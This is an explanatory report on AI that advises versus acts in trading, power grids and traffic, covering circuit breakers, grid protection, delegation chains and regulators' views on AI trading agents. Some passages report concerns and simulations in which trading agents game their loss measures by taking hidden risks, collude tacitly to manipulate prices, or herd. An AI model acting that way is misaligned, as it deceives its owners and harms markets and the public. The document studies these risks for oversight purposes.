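# AI that acts on its own in financial markets, power grids and traffic, and who authorises it

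## What is the difference between AI that advises and AI that acts?

Stock exchanges, electricity grids and city road networks all rely on software that can act without human approval. An exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move by a set amount. A relay disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which engineers call load shedding. A controller at a junction gives the longer queue more green time. Most of this software follows thresholds that people set in advance, and some of it is decades old. Machine learning is now entering all three fields, more often to advise than to control. The systems are separate and have separate owners, and there is no evidence of a single state AI that steadies all three together.

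An autonomous intervention is an action that software takes on a market, grid or road network without a person first approving that action. An advisory system only recommends actions, which a person must then approve or carry out. The distinction is less clear in practice, because one product often does both, and a person who approves every recommendation gives only nominal approval.

### Where the person stands

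Sensing, recommending, deciding and acting are separate jobs, and engineers can automate any of them without automating the next. When a power line has a fault, for example, sensors register a surge in current, and software works out which stretch has failed and lists ways to feed the customers beyond it from another line. A person or software then picks one, and switches open and close to carry it out. If software does all four jobs and then measures the result of its own action, with no person between the steps, the arrangement is a closed loop.

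AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, builds on this distinction. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of dividing the work between people and AI. Under "AI-assisted full human control", software may gather and combine information and narrow the options, but a human operator carries out every action. Under "joint human-AI decision-making", either side can observe, decide and act independently, so the two need a channel that shows who is doing what, and when. Under "full AI-based control", the operator chooses which simple, self-contained functions to use, and software runs them from start to finish, ideally without the operator intervening within any of them. If something breaks, the system switches to a simpler fallback mode that lets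 people intervene in finer detail.

This is a design framework, not a survey of what grids do today. The project plans to test its ideas in six use cases, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply the framework to one working tool, GridOptions, which suggests how control-room staff can avoid overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. The tool offers only the mode with full human control, and the researchers describe AI decision support in such control rooms as still at an early stage.

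Regulators and engineers more often talk about a "loop". In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) give the usual three positions and the infrastructure tasks they think each one suits.

| Position | Does the action wait for a person? | What the person does | Task it suits, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes | Approves or refuses each action | Restoring service after a failure |
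| Human on the loop | No | Watches, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance, steady running |
| Human out of the loop | No | Nothing in routine operation; the safety limits are already in place | Balancing load within milliseconds |

They add a fourth, "human in command", in which people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, and software works within them. Of the four positions, a legislature could plausibly occupy only this one, because members of parliament will not be in the control room.

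Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" has become a reassuring label that hides what the human does. They want designers to ask, among other questions, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs someone's go-ahead first. That question is a better test than the label, and it separates "human on the loop" (the first case) from "human in the loop" (the second) without relying on either term.

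### Rules and training

A system's autonomy does not depend on how clever it is. Rule-based automation follows thresholds that people set in advance, while a learned controller chooses its actions based on training with data or in simulation. A market circuit breaker that compares a price movement with a fixed number is fully autonomous, while a large neural network that drafts a switching plan for an engineer to sign is purely advisory.

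The label "AI" does not show whether a system advises or acts. GridOptions is labelled AI, but the method that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe is an optimisation search, not a policy trained to pick an action. It generates a varied set of plans and shows how each trades off security against complexity. Learned controllers that would act on a grid in an emergency exist as research. For example, *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation, to stop one failure from setting off the next.

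The distinction matters because anyone who has a written threshold can work out beforehand what it will do. They have to test a learned controller by running it, and the tests may not include the case that later arises. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in truly novel conditions such systems may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines or behave erratically. A fixed threshold can be just as wrong in a crisis that nobody foresaw, but someone could have read in advance how it would respond.

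### Jiaxing and Shenzhen

Two Chinese grid systems, both promoted as AI, fall on opposite sides of the line between advising and acting.

On the morning that Typhoon Co-may came ashore in Zhejiang province, Cai Yunjie, a dispatcher at State Grid's Jiaxing company, handled a tripping fault with help from "Qihang", the company's "virtual chief dispatcher", China Daily reported. The software detects anomalies, raises alerts, generates tickets, sends out work orders and makes follow-up calls. Some of this happens automatically, but it involves staff and paperwork, and nothing in the report suggests that Qihang operates switches on its own authority. Gong Liwu, another dispatcher at the company, said a pilot in the city of Pinghu had cut the time spent retrieving information by 30 per cent and raised efficiency in critical operations by more than 40 per cent. Those are the operator's own figures,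 and it is not clear what "efficiency" means here. The company is now extending Qihang to its other county-level subsidiaries.

The Shenzhen power grid system acts rather than advises. According to Xinhua's *China's first AI-powered self-healing power grid system successfully tested*, which China Daily also carried in March 2025, equipment at a 110 kV substation can detect a fault, work out how to restore supply and switch to a backup source. It did so in 17 seconds during a simulated fault. The Shenzhen power supply bureau, part of China Southern Power Grid, called this a 95 per cent improvement on manual operation. If that means 95 per cent less time, the same job would take nearly six minutes by hand. The figures are the operator's own and come from one staged trial.

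Xinhua credits "AI algorithms" without saying whether they are learned or rule-based. This is a serious omission because automatic restoration predates the trial. *最快2秒! 南海智能电网“自愈”领先国际水平* (2020), in the Guangdong local paper Nanhai Today, describes lines of the same grid group that locate a fault, isolate it and restore supply to everyone outside the damaged section in as little as two seconds. The local bureau already had more than a thousand such lines. A photograph shows a technician adjusting the set values on the line equipment, which points to rule-based automation. The two speeds are not directly comparable because these were 10 kV distribution lines, but the Shenzhen trial may have been new more for its voltage than for its use of AI.

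Sharma and Pursiainen would still require a person to approve restoring service, because errors there can do major harm. The Shenzhen bureau evidently judged otherwise, at least for this substation.

### Why speed favours autonomy

Operators usually give up the approval step because there is no time for it. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light, and much longer to understand a situation. The fastest trading systems work in microseconds, so no human can approve each order. On power grids, urgent jobs take anything from milliseconds to seconds, and Sharma and Pursiainen write that people are physically too slow for one of them, preventing cascading failures. A traffic signal cycle lasts a minute or two, so an engineer could in principle approve every change at one junction, but nobody could do it for several hundred junctions at once.

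The argument holds for particular tasks, though, not for a whole sector. A grid that needs protection within milliseconds also has congestion that operators can see coming hours ahead, so GridOptions can wait for a human. Some speed is also a choice. Six minutes without supply would be costly for the Shenzhen substation's customers, who include a high-speed railway station and the headquarters of the drone maker DJI, but nothing in Xinhua's account suggests that the delay would endanger the grid. Better service is a respectable reason to remove the person there, but it doesn't seem to be a physical necessity.

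### When approval becomes routine

Advice can turn into control without any change to the software if the person stops disagreeing with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper about AI agents in general, calls one cause "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 underlies both. The more the machine does, the less practice the operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when the machine fails. Researchers at the French grid operator RTE raised the same concern about their own control rooms in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues,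 2020), warning that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to lose their expertise, "with potentially catastrophic consequences" once the system failed.

Wrong advice from an AI can mislead even experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, which is probably more often than any hospital would tolerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a faulty AI suggestion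 when the correction took extra work.

Other studies find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine experiments that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the tasks, and the bias was weak or absent where experts did something close to their real job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a rate of 3.9 per cent among West Point cadets, against 9.0 per cent among the general public. These results give some reason to expect that a trained dispatcher who answers for the outcome will resist bad advice better than most people would. The radiologists are an exception, even though they are experts in their own field.

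None of these experiments tested grid dispatchers or traders, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. An operator could measure it by recording how often its staff overrule the software and whether they were right to. China Daily gives no such figure for Qihang. Design can also help. GridOptions shows the evidence for and against several plans, so staff have to compare them instead of just clicking "accept".

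Operators have a legal incentive to leave unclear whether a system advises or acts. Wilson and colleagues point out that certain rights under the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". Giving a human a nominal role in the decision can therefore take a system outside the scope of those rights.

### Who hands authority to the machine

Software gets its authority to act through a chain of delegation. A legislature passes an act that gives a regulator or ministry general powers, and the regulator writes rules or grants a licence. Under those rules, an operator, such as an exchange, a grid company or a city's traffic department, decides how to run its system, often with software bought from a supplier. Someone at the operator sets the software's limits and turns it on. Each step is narrower and more technical than the one before, and elected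 members take part directly only in the first, so they don't vote on individual actions such as opening a switch. Sharma and Pursiainen note that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose adding a regulatory officer who checks final decisions against set standards. In a 17-second restoration, that officer could only act beforehand, through the rules, or afterwards, through the records.

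The democratic-oversight gap is the claimed lack of any point at which elected representatives approve, or can examine, an autonomous system that affects the public. A system could have approval without being open to examination, or the reverse. Oversight may also differ between an exchange, a grid company and a traffic department.

### A hypothetical case: which districts lose power first

Suppose a city's grid suddenly runs short of supply and must shed a tenth of its load within seconds. An AI controller trained in simulation chooses which districts to disconnect and disconnects them without anyone's approval. This controller is hypothetical, but researchers have built parts of it. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) uses machine learning to help compute in real time what fraction of demand to cut at each node of a grid.

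A controller's objective can put some places at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. An algorithm that minimises power losses will tend to cut remote places before near ones, as *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) explains, because electricity that travels further loses more on the way. If cutting 10 megawatts in an outlying district saves half a megawatt in losses, and the same cut in the centre saves a tenth of a megawatt, the outlying district loses power in every emergency unless something else in the calculation changes. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) makes the more general point that the most efficient solution for a whole grid can treat particular locations unfairly because of where they sit on it. The same can happen in repairs after a disaster. When the simulated repair crews in *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) followed system-wide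 efficiency, low-demand areas that depended entirely on reconnection could wait longer for it.

Engineers can build fairness in, with some loss of efficiency. The 2024 machine-learning work does this with two settings. γ keeps any node's cut from being disproportionately high, and a smaller γ spreads the cuts more evenly. ε limits how closely the cuts may follow chosen features of the nodes. A councillor could read a written rota and see whose district came first, but the learned controller's order would become clear only after running it through many emergencies. That order would also depend on the value of γ, and in the delegation chain described, the person who sets it is most likely an engineer at the grid company or its supplier.

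## What acts automatically in financial markets, and what would AI agents change?

Simple rules halt US stock markets automatically, at thresholds that the exchanges publish. One index reading can stop trading in every listed share in the country.

These rules do not involve AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. If many agents begin trading, the rules will interrupt their orders as they do other traders' orders. Traders' current behaviour near a threshold is therefore a useful guide to what agents might do.

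### How a trading halt works

The US market-wide circuit breaker follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. Its thresholds are 7, 13 and 20 per cent below the index's closing value on the previous trading day. The table gives the thresholds for an index that closed at 7,000. Times are for New York, where the normal session runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

| Level | Fall | Index value | If reached before 3:25 p.m. | If reached later |
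|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6,510 | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 6,090 | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Suppose the index touches 6,510 at 10 a.m. Every US stock exchange stops trading, and so do the markets in share options and index futures. Fifteen minutes later the exchanges start to reopen, using auctions that match the waiting orders in each share at a single price. If the index then slides to 6,400, trading continues, because a Level 1 halt can occur only once a day. The next halt comes at 6,090. Rises never trigger a halt, and the reason for a fall makes no difference.

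The idea of pausing trading dates from the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 per cent in a day. A pause gives potential buyers time to find out what is happening and brokers time to collect the cash customers owe on losing positions.

Single shares have a separate mechanism called "limit up-limit down". Software averages the price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average, usually 5 per cent either side for large companies and 10 per cent for smaller ones. The bands are wider for very cheap shares, and for many others near the close. If the average is $100 and the band is 5 per cent, no trade can take place below $95 or above $105. If sellers push the lowest asking price down to $95, and the offers at that price are not all bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it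 for five minutes and then holds an auction.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved these bands after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when shares in some large companies briefly traded for a cent. The bands only catch sudden price moves. A share that slides 20 per cent over a day in small steps may never hit its band, because the reference price slides with it. The market-wide breaker has a fixed reference, so a slow fall will eventually trigger it too.

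### The four halts of March 2020

The exchanges first used the market-wide thresholds in their present form in March 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States. They halted trading four times in eight trading days, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time at Level 1. On the first three days, the index fell 7 per cent within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March it did so in about a second. The halt on 18 March came just before 1 p.m.

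Prices moved differently after the halts. On 9 March the index closed down 7.6 per cent, not far below its level when trading stopped. On 12 and 16 March it kept falling after the halt and closed down 9.5 and 12 per cent. On 18 March it recovered part of its loss and closed down 5.2 per cent.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the episode and concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds unchanged. Its findings carry some weight because it could examine trading records in detail, but the exchanges were judging their own rules, and there is no way to test what would have happened on 16 March without the halt. The safest conclusion is that the halts worked as the rules specified and the market did not spiral.

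### When a stabiliser makes things worse

China's experience in January 2016 was much worse. Its circuit breaker followed the CSI 300, an index of large shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, the index fell 5 per cent shortly after lunch, and the loss reached 7 per cent about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index hit the first threshold within 15 minutes of the opening and the second about two minutes after the restart, so the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The securities regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

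On an index that had closed at 7,000, the Chinese thresholds would have been 6,650 and 6,510. The second threshold shut the Chinese market for the day at a fall that would pause the US market for 15 minutes. The thresholds were also very close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so investors who wanted to sell that day had little room to do so.

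Economists call the resulting rush a magnet effect, because the threshold draws the price towards itself. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing model this mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Roughly, some investors in the model are keener on shares than others, and they borrow to buy more. An investor with $100 of savings and $100 of debt holds $200 of shares, so a fall of 50 per cent would leave them with nothing. They accept that risk as long as they can sell at any moment, but a halt would stop them selling. As the price nears the threshold, they therefore sell early to reduce their debt. The less keen investors will buy the extra shares only at a lower price, which brings the threshold closer still.

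In this model, the circuit breaker makes prices more volatile just because everyone knows it is there, and it raises the chance of a fall big enough to trigger it. This happens even though no one in the model panics or makes a mistake.

The evidence is mixed. The speed of the two Chinese collapses after trading resumed fits the model. A study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange by Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) also found that share prices accelerated as they approached their daily limits. But the effect was clear only for the upper limit and weak for the lower one, which is the limit that matters for a theory about falling markets.

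There were also other reasons for Chinese shares to fall. The central bank was letting the yuan weaken, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire, so many people wanted to sell regardless of the halt rules. In the US in March 2020, no Level 1 halt led to a Level 2 halt. On 16 March the index closed about 12 per cent down, one percentage point short of the Level 2 threshold. The threshold's pull on prices should have gone by then, though, because a 13 per cent fall doesn't halt trading after 3:25 p.m.

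The magnet effect is probably real but depends heavily on design. A borrower has a much stronger reason to sell now if a further two-point fall would end trading for the day than if a six-point fall would pause it for 15 minutes. China's circuit breaker seems to have combined the worst settings, which is an argument against those settings rather than against circuit breakers in general.

Price bands can also distort prices. On 24 August 2015 they triggered more than 1,200 trading pauses in US shares and funds. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, whose prices stay in line with the shares they hold only if traders can buy one and sell the other. Traders could not do that during a pause, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

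None of this evidence concerns AI agents, but the mechanism should carry over. An agent that learned by trial and error in a market with a circuit breaker would earn more by selling before the threshold than after it, so it could learn to sell early without anyone programming it to. The halt also helps people more than it helps software. An agent that has already read the news is likely to make the same decision 15 minutes later, unless new buyers have appeared or its owner has used the time to switch it off.

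### What AI does in trading now

Software already sends most orders on large exchanges, but for the most part AI apparently does not choose what to buy and sell. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

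Lambert (2026), in *AI in Markets*, summarised the conclusion of *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB). She wrote that AI has become more embedded in firms' processes but does not yet operate autonomously where it would face the market. The FMSB is a private body led by market participants, so this is the industry's account of itself and needs checking against other figures.

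In October 2026 the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, and 80 per cent of those had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Two per cent, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that firms remain reluctant to let agents execute trades. Fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to do so, even counting planned deployments.

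*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. People at these firms probably choose the strategy and leave conventional algorithms to carry it out, since a person could hardly approve every order.

Surveys elsewhere show similar results. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, counted 836 uses of AI. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, together under 2 per cent. Respondents classed 5 per cent of all uses as highly autonomous, with the human out of the loop. In Hong Kong, HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reported that 30 per cent of firms in a regulator's survey had adopted agentic AI and another 25 per cent were piloting it. Their uses included some trading-related activities, with varying degrees of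 human involvement. The survey covered only 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in the territory, so it describes big firms.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites an estimate that seems to contradict all this, putting algorithmic trading based on machine learning at 60 to 70 per cent of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. Some of the gap could come from counting trading volume rather than systems, because three high-frequency systems can trade more in a morning than hundreds of office assistants do in a year. But percentages that high usually refer to all algorithmic trading, most of which need not involve machine learning. Without a breakdown into rule-based and learned systems, the estimate does not establish that AI decides most trades.

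Counting firms hides how concentrated AI use is. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems in the UK survey and 62 per cent of those that mattered most to the business. If two or three of those firms changed their policy, the market could change a great deal while the survey percentages barely moved. Exchanges, not only their customers, can also bring learned components into a market. Nasdaq has SEC approval for an order type in which AI adjusts how long an order waits.

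Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and narrowly limited execution tools. The surveys fit that forecast so far, but they provide little evidence of how long bounded autonomy will last, because they rely on firms' own reports and cover plans for the next year at most.

### Herding without a conversation

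In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, judged that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that posed such risks (Bruce, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). It warned that the risk could rise rapidly. By November the committee was examining what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

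The main worry is herding, in which many traders or agents react in the same way to the same signal. This can matter even if each agent is as careful as the person it replaces. Suppose 100 funds each have a 5 per cent chance of selling heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, about five sell on a typical day, and the chance that 20 or more sell together is less than one in a million. If they all run the same model on the same data, all 100 sell together on an average of one day in 20. The average number of sellers per day is the same in both cases, but only the second market crashes, and an examiner who tested any one of its funds alone would find nothing wrong.

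Shared suppliers make the second case more likely. Lewis Silkin reports that third parties provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms in the UK survey considered highly material. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of models through an online interface for 54 per cent. According to 凤凰网, only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and one faulty software update could make several firms miscalculate their risks at once.

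But funds that share a supplier do not necessarily make the same trades. Two funds can give the same language model different instructions, data and risk limits, and get opposite answers. Similarly, in Gong's framework, the danger at the level of the market depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how tightly their decisions connect to execution, and how much supervisors can observe. The paper is conceptual, and Gong says its small empirical exercise does not validate the whole framework.

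Experiments suggest the type of AI matters too. Anand and colleagues simulated a mutual fund whose investors were all AI agents, each deciding whether to keep its shares or redeem them for cash. As with a bank, investors can have reason to leave because others are leaving, even if the fund's assets are sound. One group of agents used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running score for each action and favours the highest-scoring one. The other agents were large language models, which reasoned from a written description of the situation.

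The Q-learning agents all redeemed, even when the fund's assets were strong and there was no reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which an agent that does badly once or twice by staying in the fund stops trying it, so never learns that staying usually pays. The language models never redeemed when the assets were strong, but in middling conditions they failed to coordinate and their choices were hard to predict.

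The Q-learning agents were dangerous but consistent, so a supervisor could use a simulation to expose a run on the fund before it happened. The language models were safer on average but harder to plan for. Neither result transfers directly to a stock exchange, because the game had a single fund, no human investors and only one decision to make.

In other laboratory work, language models playing classic herding games have tended to rely on their own information more than people do, although an instruction to maximise profit could make them follow the crowd. If that held in real markets, replacing people with agents might reduce some bubbles, but it would not help when every agent starts with the same information.

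### When an agent's goal and the public's part ways

Breeden's other concern is that agents' objectives may drift, either from the goals their owners set or from those of public policy. In the first case, a fund might tell an agent to earn steady returns within a loss limit, and the agent might learn that it scores best by taking large risks that its loss measure does not pick up. The owner has every reason to find out and stop it. In the second case, the agent does exactly what its owner wants, which in a falling market is to sell before everyone else. The owner has no reason to object, even though the agent's sales add to the selling when the market can least absorb it.

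A firm's own testing might catch an agent that disobeys its instructions, but the firm has no reason to flag one that follows them. Breeden makes much the same point when she says that the question broadens from whether firms can use models well to whether the system can observe and contain what they do together.

AI trading programs could also collude without communicating. Researchers at the Wharton School simulated such programs trading with one another, as 凤凰网 describes, and found that they could drift into manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. Laws against price-fixing generally target agreements, and here there would be none. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026),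 in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. A few days later, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the risks of herd-like trading and market manipulation by self-learning algorithms, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported.

Officials agree more about the danger than about the remedy. Hall has spoken about AI and financial stability since at least *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), but in 2026 he did not ask for new regulations. Legal 500 reports that he treated agents as a new case of the old problem of delegating work to someone whose interests differ from one's own, and stressed governance, transparency and accountability under the existing rules. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, is less sure, and its *AI in Capital Markets* asks whether authorities need additional powers to act if interactions between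 models disrupt orderly trading.

The Dutch question seems the better starting point. Accountability works when someone has done something wrong, and in the 100-fund example no one has. For that situation, Breeden has suggested market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. Existing controls may not be enough at a single firm either. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour.

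### Project Logos

Very little of this debate rests on observed behaviour, and central banks have begun to build a simulation to study it. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) brings together the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two innovation centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The project will place agents built on large language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers, alongside other managers that follow fixed rules of thumb.

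Researchers can then give both kinds of manager the same conditions and compare how they divide their money. They want to see how the language models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, they also aim to study how stress and uncertainty amplify the agents' behaviour and to explore interventions that might shape it. The partners plan to deliver a proof of concept and a report on the simulation's design, the experimental framework and their observations.

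The BIS announced Logos in June 2026 and listed it as ongoing that summer, so there are no results to report. The timing matters politically because Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, and Bruce reports that she cited work with international partners on how agents might herd in a sell-off. Logos is a real answer to the committee's charge, but it is a research project and gives nobody the power to intervene.

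The design will also limit what the results can show. Portfolio managers decide how much of each asset to hold, which is slower than the high-speed trading behind a flash crash. The agents will not face ruin, impatient clients or rivals with secret strategies. A finding that one model herds may not hold for its successor a few months later, so the reusable test environment could be more useful than the first findings.

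The comparison with rule-based managers is the best feature of the plan. Funds with fixed loss limits already sell together when prices fall, so researchers who left them out of the experiment could blame AI for a problem that simple rules also cause. Breeden would also like such simulations to test remedies, including whether developers could write public policy goals into an agent's objective. An agent that holds back from selling in a crisis protects the market at its owner's expense, so private trading firms would have little reason to adopt it unless all their rivals did the same.

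### Should public money move automatically?

A trading halt does not supply buyers. In severe crises, central banks have usually lent cash or bought assets when nobody else would. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) and accompanying essays that central banks will have to do this much faster.

They argue that financial firms pursue profit in normal times, but hoard cash and sell whatever they can when they fear for their survival. Each firm has to guess whether the others are about to run, and it loses if it guesses too late. AI shortens the time needed to gather information, decide and act, so a run that once took days could be over in minutes or hours. Officials who need a day of meetings and telephone calls would respond only after the damage was done.

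Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that authorities need their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms, to ask how the firms' systems would respond to a shock and simulate the combined result. They also want facilities that trigger immediately when stress reaches a given level, under rules officials set in advance. A credible promise to intervene might even prevent the crisis. If every trading system can rely on the central bank to step in at a certain price, a strategy that pays off only below that price is no longer worth trying.

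The first half of this has support inside central banks. Breeden says that AI should transform how they monitor risk, possibly with a "digital twin" of the financial system on which they could run scenarios. Barr warns that agents acting for ordinary bank customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, which also supports the point about speed. Automatic payment is a much bigger step than better monitoring because it puts the central bank's money in a closed loop.

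Suppose a central bank set up a facility to spend up to £10 billion on government bonds at a price of 92 whenever the market price fell from 100 to 92 within a day. Software could post that offer in well under a second, so the facility would be fast enough. But suppose the price is 93 and a fund owns far more bonds than the market could absorb. The fund then has a reason to push the price down to 92 by selling a few of its bonds, because it can sell many of the rest to the central bank. If the bonds later settle at 85, a central bank that spent the full £10 billion will have lost about £760 million, although no official decided that day to take the risk.

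The promise can also encourage recklessness beforehand. Someone who buys at 93 can lose very little while the central bank is buying at 92. A cap on spending limits how much public money is at risk, but it weakens the effect Danielsson and Uthemann hope for, because traders can estimate when the £10 billion will run out. Without a cap, the promise is more convincing but the potential cost is unlimited.

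A hidden or random trigger would be harder to game, but it would reassure traders less and outsiders could no longer read it in advance, so secrecy is a poor solution. Lending against bonds is a better one than buying them. If the central bank lends £85 against a bond worth £92 and charges more than the normal market rate, a healthy fund has little reason to set off the facility deliberately, and the public loses money only if the borrower fails and the bond falls below the value of the loan. Automatic triggers have also been used outside the bond market, in Colombia, where the central bank tied currency interventions to a fixed movement in the exchange rate.

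Preparation can save a central bank time in a crisis without removing the human decision. After the UK government's "mini-budget" on Friday 23 September 2022, government bond prices collapsed and pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England announced emergency purchases the following Wednesday and went on to buy £19.3 billion of bonds. In January 2025 it opened a lending facility for pension funds and insurers, which sign up before any crisis. The terms and paperwork are ready, but officials still decide when to activate the facility.

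That arrangement would have been quick enough for 2022, when the crisis built up over days. It might not be quick enough for a run that lasts 20 minutes, the case Danielsson and Uthemann have in mind. No such run by AI agents has happened yet, and with about two firms in the UK survey reporting broadly autonomous agents, it does not look imminent. To prepare for one, a central bank could let lending start automatically up to a small limit and lapse after an hour unless officials renewed it, so that the automatic part covers only the time officials need to meet.

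## What acts automatically on power grids, and where does AI come in?

An electricity grid stores very little of the power it carries, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. The grid's frequency shows whether it does. The current alternates at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and most of Asia, and at 60 Hz in North America. Large generators all turn in step with this frequency. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the difference comes from the generators' spinning energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid.

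Small deviations in frequency happen all the time and do no harm. A deep fall is dangerous because power stations disconnect themselves to protect their turbines, which reduces supply further. Engineers have therefore built automatic defences that act long before that point. Nearly all of them are rule-based, and most are older than the current interest in AI.

### Five seconds to act

Take a 50 Hz grid whose rotating machines store 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy, and suppose it suddenly loses a power station that was supplying 2 gigawatts (GW). Each second the grid draws 2 gigawatt-seconds from the store, which is 1 per cent of it. The energy of a spinning machine depends on the square of its speed, so losing 1 per cent of the energy slows it by about half a per cent, or 0.25 Hz. As a formula:

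rate of fall = lost power × frequency ÷ (2 × stored energy) = 2 × 50 ÷ (2 × 200) = 0.25 Hz per second

If nothing responded, the frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz in about five seconds, the point at which Great Britain starts to disconnect customers. That is too little time to consult an operator, so any decision about what to do must already be programmed into a machine.

The time available depends on the stored energy. With 100 gigawatt-seconds instead of 200, the same loss would bring the grid to 48.8 Hz in about two and a half seconds. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and usually add no stored rotational energy, so a grid that relies on them has less time unless it replaces that energy another way. Long Yun, of China Southern Power Grid's dispatch centre, told a forum in Hainan that this loss of inertia was making stability harder to guarantee,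 according to 经济参考报's *电力如何被调度？* (2026).

### The automatic layers

Four kinds of automatic action protect a grid's frequency and its main lines. The table starts with the fastest.

| Layer | What triggers it | Speed | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial action scheme | A specific event, such as the loss of a particular line | Well under a second | Disconnects chosen generators or customers |
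| Under-frequency load shedding | Frequency below a fixed threshold | A fraction of a second once the frequency reaches the threshold | Disconnects blocks of customers |
| Generator response | Any significant departure from 50 Hz | Starts within a second or two, and takes 10 to 30 seconds to reach full strength | Raises or lowers output in proportion to the error |
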